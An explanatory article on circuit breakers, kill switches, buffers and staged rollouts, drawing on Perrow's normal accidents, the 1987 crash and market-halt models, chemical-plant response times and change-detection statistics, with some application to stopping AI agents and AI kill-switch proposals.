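# Circuit breakers, kill switches and deliberate slack in automated AI deployments

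## What circuit breakers, kill switches and slack are for

A circuit breaker, in the broad sense that engineers and market regulators use, is an automatic rule that pauses a process when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A kill switch is a control, manual or automatic, that stops a system outright and leaves restarting to a separate decision. Slack is time, capacity or stock that an operator keeps unused in order to absorb a disturbance. Stock exchanges, chemical plants and web services all rely on some mixture of these, and lawmakers now want something similar for AI systems. The reason is mostly speed. An automated process can do a great deal of damage before anybody has understood that something is wrong, and it needs no bad intention to do so; a wrong setting or a worn part is enough. (In machine learning, "circuit breakers" also names a method of training models to refuse harmful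 requests, which is a different thing.)

### Complexity and coupling

Much of the thinking about such failures goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who set out to explain the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

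*Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999) calls an accident "normal" when it follows from the way the system is built, regardless of how often it happens. Such accidents are rare. Two properties of a system make them possible.

One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. Perrow's examples include a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. Oil seeped from the torn tank into the adjacent pump room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine, but they were close enough together for one to form.

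The other is tight coupling, in which one part's failure reaches the next with no time or room to intervene. Perrow lists signs of it that can be checked in a real plant. Processing cannot wait, as with the almost instantaneous reactions in a chemical plant. The steps run in a fixed order, and only one route leads to the product. Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack, and designers have to plan any buffers, backups and substitutes in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, reorder the work or find a substitute on the spot. Coupling is a matter of degree. Even at Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed for cooling a core. One soon failed, and the other ran for days.

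A system can have one of these properties without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everyone can see why, but nobody can keep the failure from spreading. A university is full of unexpected interactions but has time to replace an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. Perrow worried about systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants. Nygard (2007), a software engineer, puts ordinary web architecture in the same class in the blog post *normal accidents*. In Nygard's example, a new release uses slightly more processor time per transaction, which can push a server to the point where tasks compete for the processor. Waiting times lengthen and the server spends more time switching between tasks, which lengthens waiting times further.

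### The case for loosening

Complexity is hard to reduce directly because nobody can list unexpected interactions in advance, and guarding against each known failure leaves the unknown ones open. Coupling can be reduced without that knowledge. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, make the general point with lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink. Reducing coupling suits accidents that nobody intends. In the pure case that Perrow describes, designers, managers and operators all did their jobs tolerably well, so there is no culprit to deter and no lapse for better training to correct. An engineer can still reduce the number of paths by which the failure spreads, or slow its spread.

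Perrow himself was more pessimistic, arguing that systems that could kill hundreds of people at once should be abandoned, scaled back sharply or completely redesigned. Dulac and colleagues think this goes too far, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Duplicate parts add complexity, whereas decoupling often removes it. They think air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. Controllers work in separate sectors with strict limits on how aircraft pass between them, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. Perrow also cites these separation rules as a success, so the two sides disagree less about whether decoupling works than about how often it is practical. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, decoupled designs can usually reach the same basic goals, whereas Perrow saw no clear solution except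 massive redesign and the inefficiency that comes with it.

Tight coupling is usually deliberate because it increases throughput, so loosening a system means giving some of that up. Perrow notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The measures described below also reduce speed or output somewhat, and each adds a part that can itself fail, so safety devices sometimes cause accidents. But the case for loosening holds even if Perrow is wrong that system accidents are inevitable. By his own account, single-component failures are vastly more common, and these too do less harm when they cannot spread to the next part.

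### Six measures and the links they loosen

A *price band* is a range around a recent price. Trading continues inside the range, but trades outside it are not allowed. Traders and trading programs read the latest price and act on it, so the band weakens the link between one wild order and everyone else's decisions. Similarly, a shop till that blocks a charge of three hundred dollars for a three-dollar loaf stops the mistake at the counter.

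A *rate limit* caps how many actions a system may take in a given time. It doesn't prevent or fix faults, but it limits the loss they can cause. If a bank allows a card only a few small withdrawals a day, a thief can take some money, but most of the balance will still be there when the owner notices. The cap also stops honest customers from withdrawing more when they need it.

In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a change to a small share of users or machines first and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. If a million machines receive identical software at the same moment, a single mistake can make them all fail together. Staging can confine the mistake to the early groups, but only if the company waits long enough between stages for problems to appear.

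*Automatic halts and kill switches* cut the connection altogether. A household circuit breaker disconnects the kitchen when its wiring carries too much current, but leaves the lights on upstairs. The red button beside an escalator is an everyday kill switch that anyone may press, but it works only if someone does. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts the death of a man who fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. An automatic halt needs no bystander, but it responds only to what its sensors measure, so it misses any failure that doesn't change the measured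 quantity.

*Manual override* is a person's power to take control from an automated system or countermand it, as when a driver cancels cruise control by touching the brake. It loosens the link between the machine's decision and its effect. Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for fast, central responses, while complexity calls for the judgement of somebody close to the fault, and he doubted that one organisation could supply both. An override is an attempt to supply both by letting the machine act fast while keeping a person who can overrule it. But that person needs time to understand what is happening, which a tightly coupled system lacks.

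A *buffer* is slack placed between two parts so that the first can fail for a while before the second runs short. A household with a week's food in the cupboard can still eat dinner when the shop is closed. *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) gives a software example in which the service that authorises card payments is down, and the shop's system can queue the payment and deal with it later. Unlike the other measures, a buffer needs no alarm or decision at the moment of failure. But once the queue is full or the cupboard is empty, the two parts are tightly coupled again.

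### Where the ideas came from

The term "circuit breaker" comes from electricity. Thomas Edison described an early one in a patent application of 1879, although his distribution system used fuses, strips of metal that melt under too much current and must then be replaced. A breaker opens the circuit and can be reset. Makers of industrial machinery developed the emergency stop, which a standard from the ISO (1996), the international standards body, defines as a manually actuated device. The standard requires a reset before any restart. Machine Design's *designing e stop switches* explains that the button latches when someone pushes it, and an operator must twist it or turn a key before the machine can run again. This extra step is meant to make restarting a separate decision.

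Refineries and chemical plants automated emergency shutdown with safety instrumented systems, which are sets of sensors, logic and valves that halt the process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) treats these systems as the model for current proposals about AI and notes that an AI kill switch could mean anything from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a data center. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), contrasted the single big switch in a factory with AI, where a kill switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

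Financial markets took up the term after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares, fell 22.6 percent in a day. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) described a chain of events that fits Perrow's account well. Falling prices set off mechanical selling by institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as the market drops to limit losses. Other firms sold because they expected more of this selling, and their sales pushed prices down to where the portfolio insurers had to sell again. Arbitrage, which is trading on price gaps between the futures and stock markets, spread the selling pressure from one market to the other.

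By the next day trading was stopping without a plan, stock by stock and exchange by exchange. The task force argued for circuit breakers on the grounds that halts would happen in any case, and that without arrangements made beforehand the markets would be left with "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". In October 1988 the exchanges adopted planned halts of one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous close and two hours if it fell 400, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998). The purpose was to make the stops orderly. The regulators who approved the rule said it was not an attempt to keep prices from reaching new levels.

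Software engineers also borrowed the electrical metaphor. Nygard popularised the circuit breaker pattern in the book *Release It!*, which was influenced in part by a popular work on disasters that drew on Perrow. When a service stops responding, the programs that call it keep waiting and tying up memory or connections, until they too run out of resources and stop responding to their own callers. Fowler describes a breaker that wraps the call and counts failures. In his sample code, the fifth failure trips the breaker, and subsequent calls immediately return an error without reaching the service. After a tenth of a second, the breaker lets one trial call through. If it succeeds, normal traffic resumes; if it fails, the wait begins again. Unlike a machine's emergency stop, this breaker resets without human approval, which is reasonable when resetting too early causes only one failed call. Fowler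 still wants staff to be able to trip or reset it by hand.

### Safe states and spurious trips

All of these stops depend on a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm. For the kitchen circuit, that state is "off". A chemical reactor holds material under heat and pressure that the running process keeps in check, so cutting the power abruptly can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Plants therefore shut down in a fixed sequence, with trained operators following written procedures. Whether a stationary car is safe depends on where it is, so an automated car whose sensors fail in the fast lane of a motorway needs some way of reaching the shoulder before it stops.

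Railways met this problem early, because a stopped train is an obstacle to the next one. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required the rear guard of a stopped train to go back along the line for at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. The worst case in Perez's history is the Lac-Mégantic disaster of July 2013. A freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope in Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. Everyone treated "engine off" as the safe state, but with the engine off, the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled more than seven miles into the town and derailed, killing forty-seven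 people.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez objects that it does not settle what counts as a safe state. This matters for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, because an agent halted midway may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. A clean stop has to resolve each of them.

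A spurious trip is a stop that fires when nothing is wrong. Any threshold low enough to be useful will cause some, and designers spend much of their effort balancing spurious trips against missed faults. The common household breaker cuts a very large current at once but allows a small excess for a while, because a motor draws a brief surge whenever it starts. Thresholds can also become outdated. The market halts of 1988 first fired on 27 October 1997, after a fall of 350 points. The index had nearly quadrupled since the rule was written, but the first trigger had risen only from 250 points to 350, so a drop of about 4.5 percent was enough to halt trading, compared with roughly 12 percent originally. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that the markets had been working properly and that there had been no need to stop them.

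An operator who fears needless shutdowns may weaken the stop mechanism. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because officials expected pranksters to press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

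## When an automatic stop comes in time

An automatic stop prevents a harm only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. Its response time is the sum of the detection latency, the time to decide and the time for the stop to take effect. That sum has to be shorter than the time the failure needs to do unacceptable damage:

detection + decision + action < time available

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) applies this condition to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 26.7-kilometre underground ring near Geneva, where beams of protons collide. Sakharov splits the left side of the condition into the times needed to notice the fault, evaluate it, send a signal, move the equipment and let the machine settle. If a person has to evaluate the fault, that step alone can take seconds or minutes.

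How quickly an automatic stop must act depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. Stray protons can heat a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting well before they damage any metal, so a stop that comes too late to keep the magnet superconducting may still prevent damage to the metal. An operator therefore has to choose a damage limit before judging whether a stop is fast enough.

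The collider also shows how widely the time available to respond can vary. The protons complete a turn in about 90 microseconds. Some failures make the beam dangerous within one or a few turns, and only dedicated hardware can remove it that quickly. Others take seconds or longer, which gives software time to diagnose them. A few, mostly during injection or extraction of the beam, happen too fast for any possible system to detect and stop. For these, CERN relies on absorbers and collimators, solid blocks that shield fragile equipment from a stray beam without needing an alarm. Software has equivalents, such as a cap on the size of a payment or an account that lacks permission to delete anything.

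### How plants and cars apply the condition

The chemical industry calls the time available the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems, engineers specify response times short enough to bring the process to a safe state within that period.

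Ed Marszal, a member of the committee that maintains the standard, thinks this wording misleads people. In a January 2025 podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, Marszal describes a reactor whose coolant pump fails. The coolant keeps moving for a while before heat builds up, and the temperature takes longer still to reach the trip point, the value at which the safety system acts. The sensor lags further because it sits in a metal sleeve that has to warm up first. By then, the process safety time may have been running for minutes that the safety system could not use. Marszal said that the next edition would base the requirement on a "maximum equipment response time", which starts when the sensor reads the trip value. The trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) makes the same split between the time to trip and the response time left afterwards.

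Suppose the vessel ruptures ten minutes after the pump fails, and the sensor reading reaches the trip point after eight. A valve that takes three minutes to close will finish closing a minute after the rupture. Engineers can start the clock at either the pump failure or the trip point, as long as they use the same start for the time available and the time the equipment needs. If they compare the valve's three minutes with the full ten, they will wrongly conclude that it is fast enough, because eight of those minutes pass before the valve starts to close.

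The trip point can be moved within limits. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), reprinting guidance from the standard's 2003 edition, places it outside the normal operating range but below the hazardous value, with an allowance for measurement error and response time. A slower valve therefore needs a trip point closer to normal operation, where spurious trips are more likely. Marszal's firm starts from a default of ten seconds for the whole response, with one second for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve, because valves move at roughly an inch per second. A 30-inch valve would take about 30 seconds, so it needs an exception to the default.

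Engineers often aim to respond within half the process safety time. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), which counts from the trip point, explains that the other half allows for equipment slowing with age as valves stick and sensors foul. This margin lets the response time double, which is equivalent to slowing by about 7 percent a year for ten years. That is generous for an electrical relay, but a valve that slowed by 10 percent a year would take 2.7 times as long after ten years. Dearden proposes estimating the ageing of each part separately and requiring the aged times to fit, though he offers his default rates only "for want of anything better". Marszal also rejects the rule of half and requires only that the whole function be faster than the equipment limit. However, barely meeting that limit when new is risky if any part slows down in service.

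Carmakers apply the same condition under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the hazardous event. When a function is spread over many small computers, each adds delay. A central computer removes some of the delay but becomes a single point of failure. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies these intervals to networks of connected devices. It defines the fault-tolerant interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible failure, so designers have to plan for the fastest case, even if most faults develop more slowly.

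### How fast the damage grows

If a failure does damage at a constant rate *r*, it reaches a limit *L* after a time *L/r*, and halving the response time halves the damage. The tianpan.co blog post *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* applies this to an AI agent that makes 50 paid calls a second at five cents each. Each minute of delay after the decision to stop it costs 150 dollars. These figures are illustrative, but the sources of delay are ordinary. A kill switch is often a setting that servers look up. If a cache keeps the old value for up to 60 seconds and each server checks the cache once a minute, the average server stops after about a minute, and the last one in a large fleet after nearly two.

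Damage that feeds on itself grows exponentially, as when programs copy a corrupt record and pass it on to other programs that do the same. Starting from *D₀*, the damage after time *t* is *D₀·e^(t/τ)*, where *τ* is the time in which it grows by a factor of about 2.7. Setting this equal to the limit and solving for time gives

time available = τ · ln(L / D₀)

Suppose the number of corrupt records starts at one and doubles every minute, which makes *τ* about 1.44 minutes. If the operator can tolerate a million corrupt records, the system must be stopped within about 20 minutes. Stopping it after 10 minutes would leave only about a thousand. Halving the response time therefore cuts the damage by a factor of about a thousand, whereas it would only halve the damage if records were corrupted at a constant rate.

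Because the time available for a stop grows with the logarithm of the limit, an operator who lowers the limit from a million records to 100,000 loses only 3.3 minutes. Setting the alarm to go off at 100 records instead of 1,000 also gains only 3.3 minutes, and it may cause more spurious trips.

A rate limit can turn exponential growth into linear growth. If the whole system in this example can write at most 1,000 records a minute, the corruption doubles as before until it hits that cap, after about ten and a half minutes and 1,400 records. It then takes almost seventeen hours to reach a million, which gives people time to step in when they would otherwise have been far too slow.

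The cap has to cover the whole system. If each program has its own allowance and the failure can start new programs, the total still grows exponentially. Each action also has to be limited in size, because a command to delete a database counts as only one action.

Some failures grow at a pace between these two. In *Spatio-temporal propagation of cascading overload failures*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2015) simulated a grid whose nodes carry traffic for one another. A node fails when its load exceeds its original load by more than a set tolerance. When they removed a patch of nodes, failures spread outwards in a ring at almost constant speed. The number of new failures per step rose as the ring widened and fell once it neared the edge of the grid. The area covered by a ring spreading this way is proportional to the square of the time elapsed, so halving the response time cuts the damage to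 about a quarter.

In the same model, more tolerance slowed the front, and above a critical level the failures did not spread at all. Tolerance is a form of slack that leaves more time to respond, while better sensors and quicker valves make the response faster. Zhao and colleagues found similar speeds on real road networks, but they warn that overloads may travel much faster in networks without geography, where any node is only a few steps from any other. Many software systems look more like these networks than like road networks.

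Other failures damage nearly everything they can reach before anyone notices. Suppose a bad update reaches each healthy machine with the same probability every second, so that the number of healthy machines shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in each interval *τ*. A stop after 6*τ* saves a quarter of one percent of the machines. Halving the response time to 3*τ* saves 5 percent, and halving it again saves 22 percent. An operator could spend heavily on faster alarms and gain almost nothing until the response time came close to *τ*. If the update reaches all machines at the same moment, no stop can help, and the protection has to be in place beforehand.

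### Work already under way

Many stops block new work but let work in progress finish. If a service starts 1,000 requests a second and each takes three seconds, about 3,000 are in progress at any moment (a relation known as Little's law). Those 3,000 still run to completion after the stop, so if the failure does damage at a constant rate, the effect is the same as responding three seconds later. If another machine is working through a backlog of 50,000 tasks at the same speed, clearing it takes a further 50 seconds unless the stop also reaches that machine.

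Whatever a stop leaves behind matters much more when growth is exponential. Suppose a stop removes all but one of a million copies of the record that doubles every minute. If that copy can still spread, the operator has gained about 20 minutes before there are a million again. A stop that leaves a thousand copies gains only about 10. A thorough stop may therefore be worth more than a slightly faster one, especially if the operator does not know where all the copies are.

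### Speed against false alarms

Detection takes time because even healthy systems produce noisy readings. A monitor that reacts to the first odd reading is fast but usually wrong. Statisticians call the study of this tradeoff sequential change detection, and their standard tool is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954.

A web service might normally fail on 0.1 percent of requests, until a fault raises the share to 0.2 percent. CUSUM scores each request by the natural logarithm of how many times as likely its outcome is under the fault as in normal operation. A failed request scores about 0.69 (the logarithm of two), and a successful one scores about minus 0.001. The monitor keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. In normal operation, the total tends to fall and keeps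 returning to zero. After the fault begins, it rises by an average of *I* per request, here about 0.0004. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect the fault.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can avoid this trade. If false alarms are on average at least *γ* observations apart, then for large *γ* the average delay in the worst case is at least about

ln(γ) / I

and CUSUM comes close to that minimum. The logarithm is good news for operators. Making false alarms ten times rarer costs about 6,000 more requests, or six seconds for a service that handles 1,000 a second. A standard approximation for CUSUM puts the average delay in this example at about 24 seconds with one false alarm a day, and about 39 seconds with one a year.

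Small changes take longer to detect. For small shifts, *I* falls roughly with the square of the shift, so a fault half as large takes nearly four times as long to find. Six seconds hardly matter if the damage doubles every hour, but if it doubles every second, it grows 64-fold in that time. These results assume that the engineer knows the normal error rate, has tuned the test for roughly the right fault, and is watching independent events. Real errors tend to come in bursts, which cause more false alarms than the formula predicts.

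Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, combine detection and response in one bound for AI systems. CENTRY is a proposed monitor that infers hidden risk levels for an AI system's data, hardware and model from its behaviour, and restricts a component when its estimated risk exceeds a budget. Their time-to-containment theorem states that the expected time from the start of a risky episode to its containment is at most

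Δ/c + V/(αη − ε)

In the first term, which covers detection, *Δ* is the distance from the monitor's estimate at the start to the new level of risk, and *c* is the average speed at which the estimate is guaranteed to climb. In the second term, which covers the response, *V* is the expected squared excess over the budget at detection, and *η* is the excess that the operator accepts as safe. Regulation removes at least a fraction *α* of the excess per step on average, apart from an error of at most *ε*. A higher alarm threshold makes false alarms exponentially rarer but reduces *c*, and the guarantee no longer holds if *c* reaches zero.

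The assumptions are strong, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge. The theorem assumes that the detection delay is finite. Their supporting result assumes simple linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and a monitor that is given the new drift in risk from the moment it begins. A real monitor has to detect that something has changed, which accounts for most of the CUSUM delay. The second term assumes that regulation shrinks the excess, on average, at every step until the system is safe. The bound also applies only to averages. Their version that holds with 95 percent confidence makes both terms forty times larger if the allowed error is split evenly between them. The theorem is useful as a list of quantities to measure in a deployed system, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular AI system can be contained in time.

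### Failures without a signal

If the monitored quantity behaves the same during a failure as in normal operation, *I* is zero and no threshold will help. An AI agent that files plausible but wrong invoices may cause no technical errors, so an error counter stays flat. The wrong invoices then go unnoticed until someone complains or an audit finds them.

If reviewers check one output in a thousand at random and recognise 80 percent of the bad ones they see, the first bad output they catch will be, on average, the 1,250th to occur. At one bad output a minute, that takes about 21 hours. Doubling the number of checks halves the average wait but takes more of the reviewers' time.

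A crashed computer sends no error report, but engineers can sometimes arrange for the crash to be detected anyway. *Why a Global Time is Needed in a Dependable SoS* (Kopetz, 2014) describes components that send a regular sign of life, so that a missing message counts as an alarm. If the sender's and receiver's clocks are synchronised, the receiver knows exactly when to expect each message and can quickly notice when one is missing. This catches crashes but not errors such as wrong invoices, because a program can send its sign of life on schedule while doing the wrong thing.

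The monitor can also fail silently, which looks much like normal operation. Sakharov proposes requiring continuous permission to operate, which lapses whenever the state of the protection is uncertain. This causes more spurious trips. Too many waste running time and can hide real faults among the needless stops, but designers of critical systems usually accept some because the alternative is to run unprotected without knowing it.

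### A staged rollout in numbers

A staged rollout changes the timing in a way that is easy to misjudge. Take the web service with 1,000 requests a second, and suppose the fault comes from a new release. The company wants a test that wrongly rejects a good release one time in a thousand and catches the faulty one 90 percent of the time. Unlike CUSUM, this test looks at the data once, after a fixed number of requests *n*. The usual normal approximation gives

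n = (3.09·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28·√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where *p₀* is 0.001 and *p₁* is 0.002, and 3.09 and 1.28 are the normal quantiles for the two error rates. The answer is about 24,000 requests.

If everyone gets the new release at once, it handles 24,000 requests in 24 seconds. If it gets only 1 percent of traffic, it takes 40 minutes to handle that many. The fault adds one error per thousand requests, so about 24 excess errors occur before detection in both cases. If the rollback then takes ten minutes, about 600 more excess errors occur with the full release, compared with about 6 at 1 percent of traffic.

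| Share of traffic on the new release | Time to detect | Excess errors before detection | Excess errors during rollback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 seconds | 24 | 600 | 624 |
| 10% | 4 minutes | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| 1% | 40 minutes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 6 hours 40 minutes | 24 | 0.6 | about 25 |

For this kind of fault, staging reduces the harm done by a slow rollback but not the harm done during detection, because the test needs the same number of requests at any exposure. A company that could withdraw a release instantly would gain almost nothing from staging, and would wait 40 minutes instead of 24 seconds to learn whether the release was good. The gains also shrink quickly as exposure falls. Cutting exposure from 10 percent to 1 percent avoids 54 errors, while cutting it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent avoids about five more and adds six hours to the wait.

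A company that ends the test early loses most of the protection. After ten minutes at 1 percent of traffic, the new release has handled 6,000 requests. A good release would produce about six errors by then, and the faulty one about twelve. To keep false alarms below one in a thousand, the threshold for stopping has to be sixteen errors, so the test catches the faulty release only about one time in six.

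The calculation assumes that the company knows the normal error rate and that errors are independent. If the company has to estimate the normal rate from a comparison group of equal size, the new release needs about 57,000 requests instead of 24,000. Using the other 99 percent of traffic for comparison avoids nearly all of that increase. If errors cluster, the sample must be larger because each request provides less information. The calculation also assumes that the fault appears at once and affects the first users the same way as everyone else. A slow memory leak, or an error that only one country's customers trigger, can go unnoticed during a 40-minute stage.

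Finally, the harm has to stay within the stage. If the new release corrupts data that other servers share, and the corruption spreads exponentially, a 1 percent stage only divides the starting damage *D₀* by 100. That adds *τ*·ln(100) to the time available, which is less than seven minutes if the damage doubles every minute, but detection takes about 39 minutes longer.

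## How a stop can cause harm of its own: what the models say

Traders who expect a trading halt may sell before it comes, which moves prices faster towards the halt threshold and can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) gave an early formal account of it for traders who have to trade for reasons of their own, such as a fund that owes cash to its clients. Without the risk of a halt, the fund would wait until there were enough buyers to absorb the sale. If a halt might stop it from selling later, it sells early, when there are fewer buyers and the same sale moves the price further. When many funds do this at once, the price swings more than it would have without the halt.

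Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that closes a large market and a smaller one together. In the model, traders move to the smaller market before the halt. The large market becomes calmer but harder to trade in, while price swings grow in the smaller one.

### A market with nothing else wrong

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) derives the magnet effect in a market with no hidden information and no shortage of buyers. The market's one stock pays a dividend at the end of the day, and news about the dividend arrives continuously. Optimists, who are right about how fast the dividend grows, start with 90 percent of the wealth. Pessimists start with the other 10 percent and expect growth to be two percentage points a day lower. Trading stops for the rest of the day if the price falls 5 percent.

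Without a halt, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock than they could otherwise afford. The pessimists sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Both positions are risky, but investors can adjust them from minute to minute. The price is a weighted average of what the two groups think the stock is worth:

price = 1 / (*w*ₒ/*V*ₒ + *w*ₚ/*V*ₚ)

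where *V*ₒ and *V*ₚ are the optimists' and pessimists' valuations, and *w*ₒ and *w*ₚ are their shares of total wealth. As long as the optimists have most of the money, the price stays close to their valuation.

Nobody can trade once the market closes, so an optimist with borrowed money could be wiped out before the end of the day. Investors in this model refuse any risk of ruin, so the optimists sell until they hold only what they own outright. For the market to clear, the price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their wealth into the stock. When the market closes, the price equals the pessimists' valuation, however little money they have.

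Suppose trading halts a quarter of the way through the day, when the pessimists value the stock about 1.5 percent lower than the optimists do. The bad news that pushed the price down has also cut the optimists' share of the wealth to about 80 percent. In an open market, the price would be about 0.3 percent below the optimists' valuation, according to the formula. With the halt it is 1.5 percent below, so the halt has lowered the price by about 1.2 percent.

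The optimists can foresee this, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. In the same example, volatility (the typical size of price moves, expressed per day) rises to 6 percent at the threshold, compared with about 3 percent without a halt. Three quarters of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold reaches only 4.5 percent, because the two valuations converge as the dividend approaches. Higher volatility makes the price more likely to hit the threshold within the next ten or thirty minutes, which is the magnet effect. The effect at the threshold is stronger when there are fewer pessimists, because the price has further to fall from the optimists' valuation to the pessimists'.

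In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) add that returns become more negatively skewed near the threshold, meaning large falls become more likely relative to large rises. Trading volume also jumps. Both fit the mechanism, since volatility increases as the price drops and the optimists are selling.

In the 2017 draft, the halt makes very large daily price ranges, those above 6.5 percent, less likely, but it makes ranges between 4.5 and 6.5 percent more likely. Chen and colleagues also warn regulators against choosing a threshold from prices recorded before the halt was introduced, because the halt changes how often prices fall far enough to trigger it.

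The doubling of volatility depends on an extreme assumption that the dividend can move by any amount in any length of time, so any borrowing risks ruin. The draft also tests a version in which the day's moves are limited and optimists can keep some borrowed money through a closure. In that version, the halt still lowers prices and raises volatility when optimists start with 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, but it does the opposite when they start with 90 percent, as in the main example. The model shows how a halt can destabilise a market that would otherwise work, but its figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real market. Tests on real markets have given mixed results.

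Whether a halt does more harm than good also depends on why people trade. Some trade to pass a risk to somebody better able to bear it, and a halt leaves them holding that risk. Others bet on mistaken beliefs, and a halt saves them money. The saving is small in the draft's example, where the halt raises the pessimists' average end-of-day share of wealth from 9.57 to 9.64 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that overall welfare can rise or fall, depending on which motive dominates.

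### The case for halting

A model in which markets work perfectly leaves out the main reasons for halting them. *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) starts from the fact that buyers must place orders before they know everything relevant to their decision. A market order accepts whatever price is available, and a limit order sets a maximum price, but neither can depend on how many other people are about to buy or sell. This matters little on a quiet day, but after a huge wave of selling it can push prices far from where fully informed traders would have set them. A well-designed halt gives buyers time to learn how large the wave is.

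*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes a related argument from Kodres and O'Brien (1994) that price limits help people who supply liquidity but cannot watch the market all the time. The limits reduce the risk of an unexpected price move, so these people can take on more of other people's risk. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy treats this as an exception, because in most models stopping trade is harmful compared with letting it continue.

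Halts can also prevent runs, in which people sell only because they fear that others will sell first. In the model in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018), investors may later have to sell an asset at whatever price it fetches, and they gradually receive news about whether this will happen. Each sale lowers the price for the next seller. Investors do best as a group by holding on until the outcome is known, but each gains by selling before the others. With the study's numbers, somebody should do so once the chance of a forced sale is between 67 and 80 percent. A halt makes everyone wait while more news arrives.

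Magnani and Munro then had people play this game for money. Halts raised players' earnings when the news was informative and lowered them when it was less informative. In some sessions with less informative news, the prospect of a halt also made people sell earlier. A pause is therefore most useful when people can learn something during it.

Whether a circuit breaker does harm can also depend on its threshold. Draus and Van Achter (2012), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs*, model two rounds of trading in which investors learn only in the second whether they need cash. With a very loose threshold the breaker never trips, while a very tight one can block trade in both rounds. If investors fear large losses, a threshold in between can stop a panic in the first round and let those who need cash sell in the second. But if they fear only small losses, few sell in the first round, and a tight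 threshold halts trading in the second, when some need cash. Investors who foresee this halt may sell in the first round to avoid it.

In practice, a regulator often cannot tell whether investors are selling out of panic or because they need cash. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) therefore bases the threshold on how likely investors are to need cash now or later. The threshold should be loose when they are likely to need it now, and tight when they are moderately likely to need it later, since many will then sell early out of fear. When a later need is unlikely but possible, a very tight threshold leads more people to sell early without good reason, because it limits how far the price can fall and so makes selling early less costly.

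### Triggers other than price

A price threshold can halt trading during an orderly fall on bad news as well as during a panic. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) propose halting when volatility reaches a set level instead. In their model, investors' estimates of the chance of a halt affect the price, and a price threshold draws the price towards it. A volatility threshold reduces the extra volatility caused by anticipating a halt. This makes sense for slow declines, because investors then have no halt to escape. But heavy selling raises volatility, so traders who expect a volatility halt might still help to cause one. Lera and colleagues present the idea as a first step.

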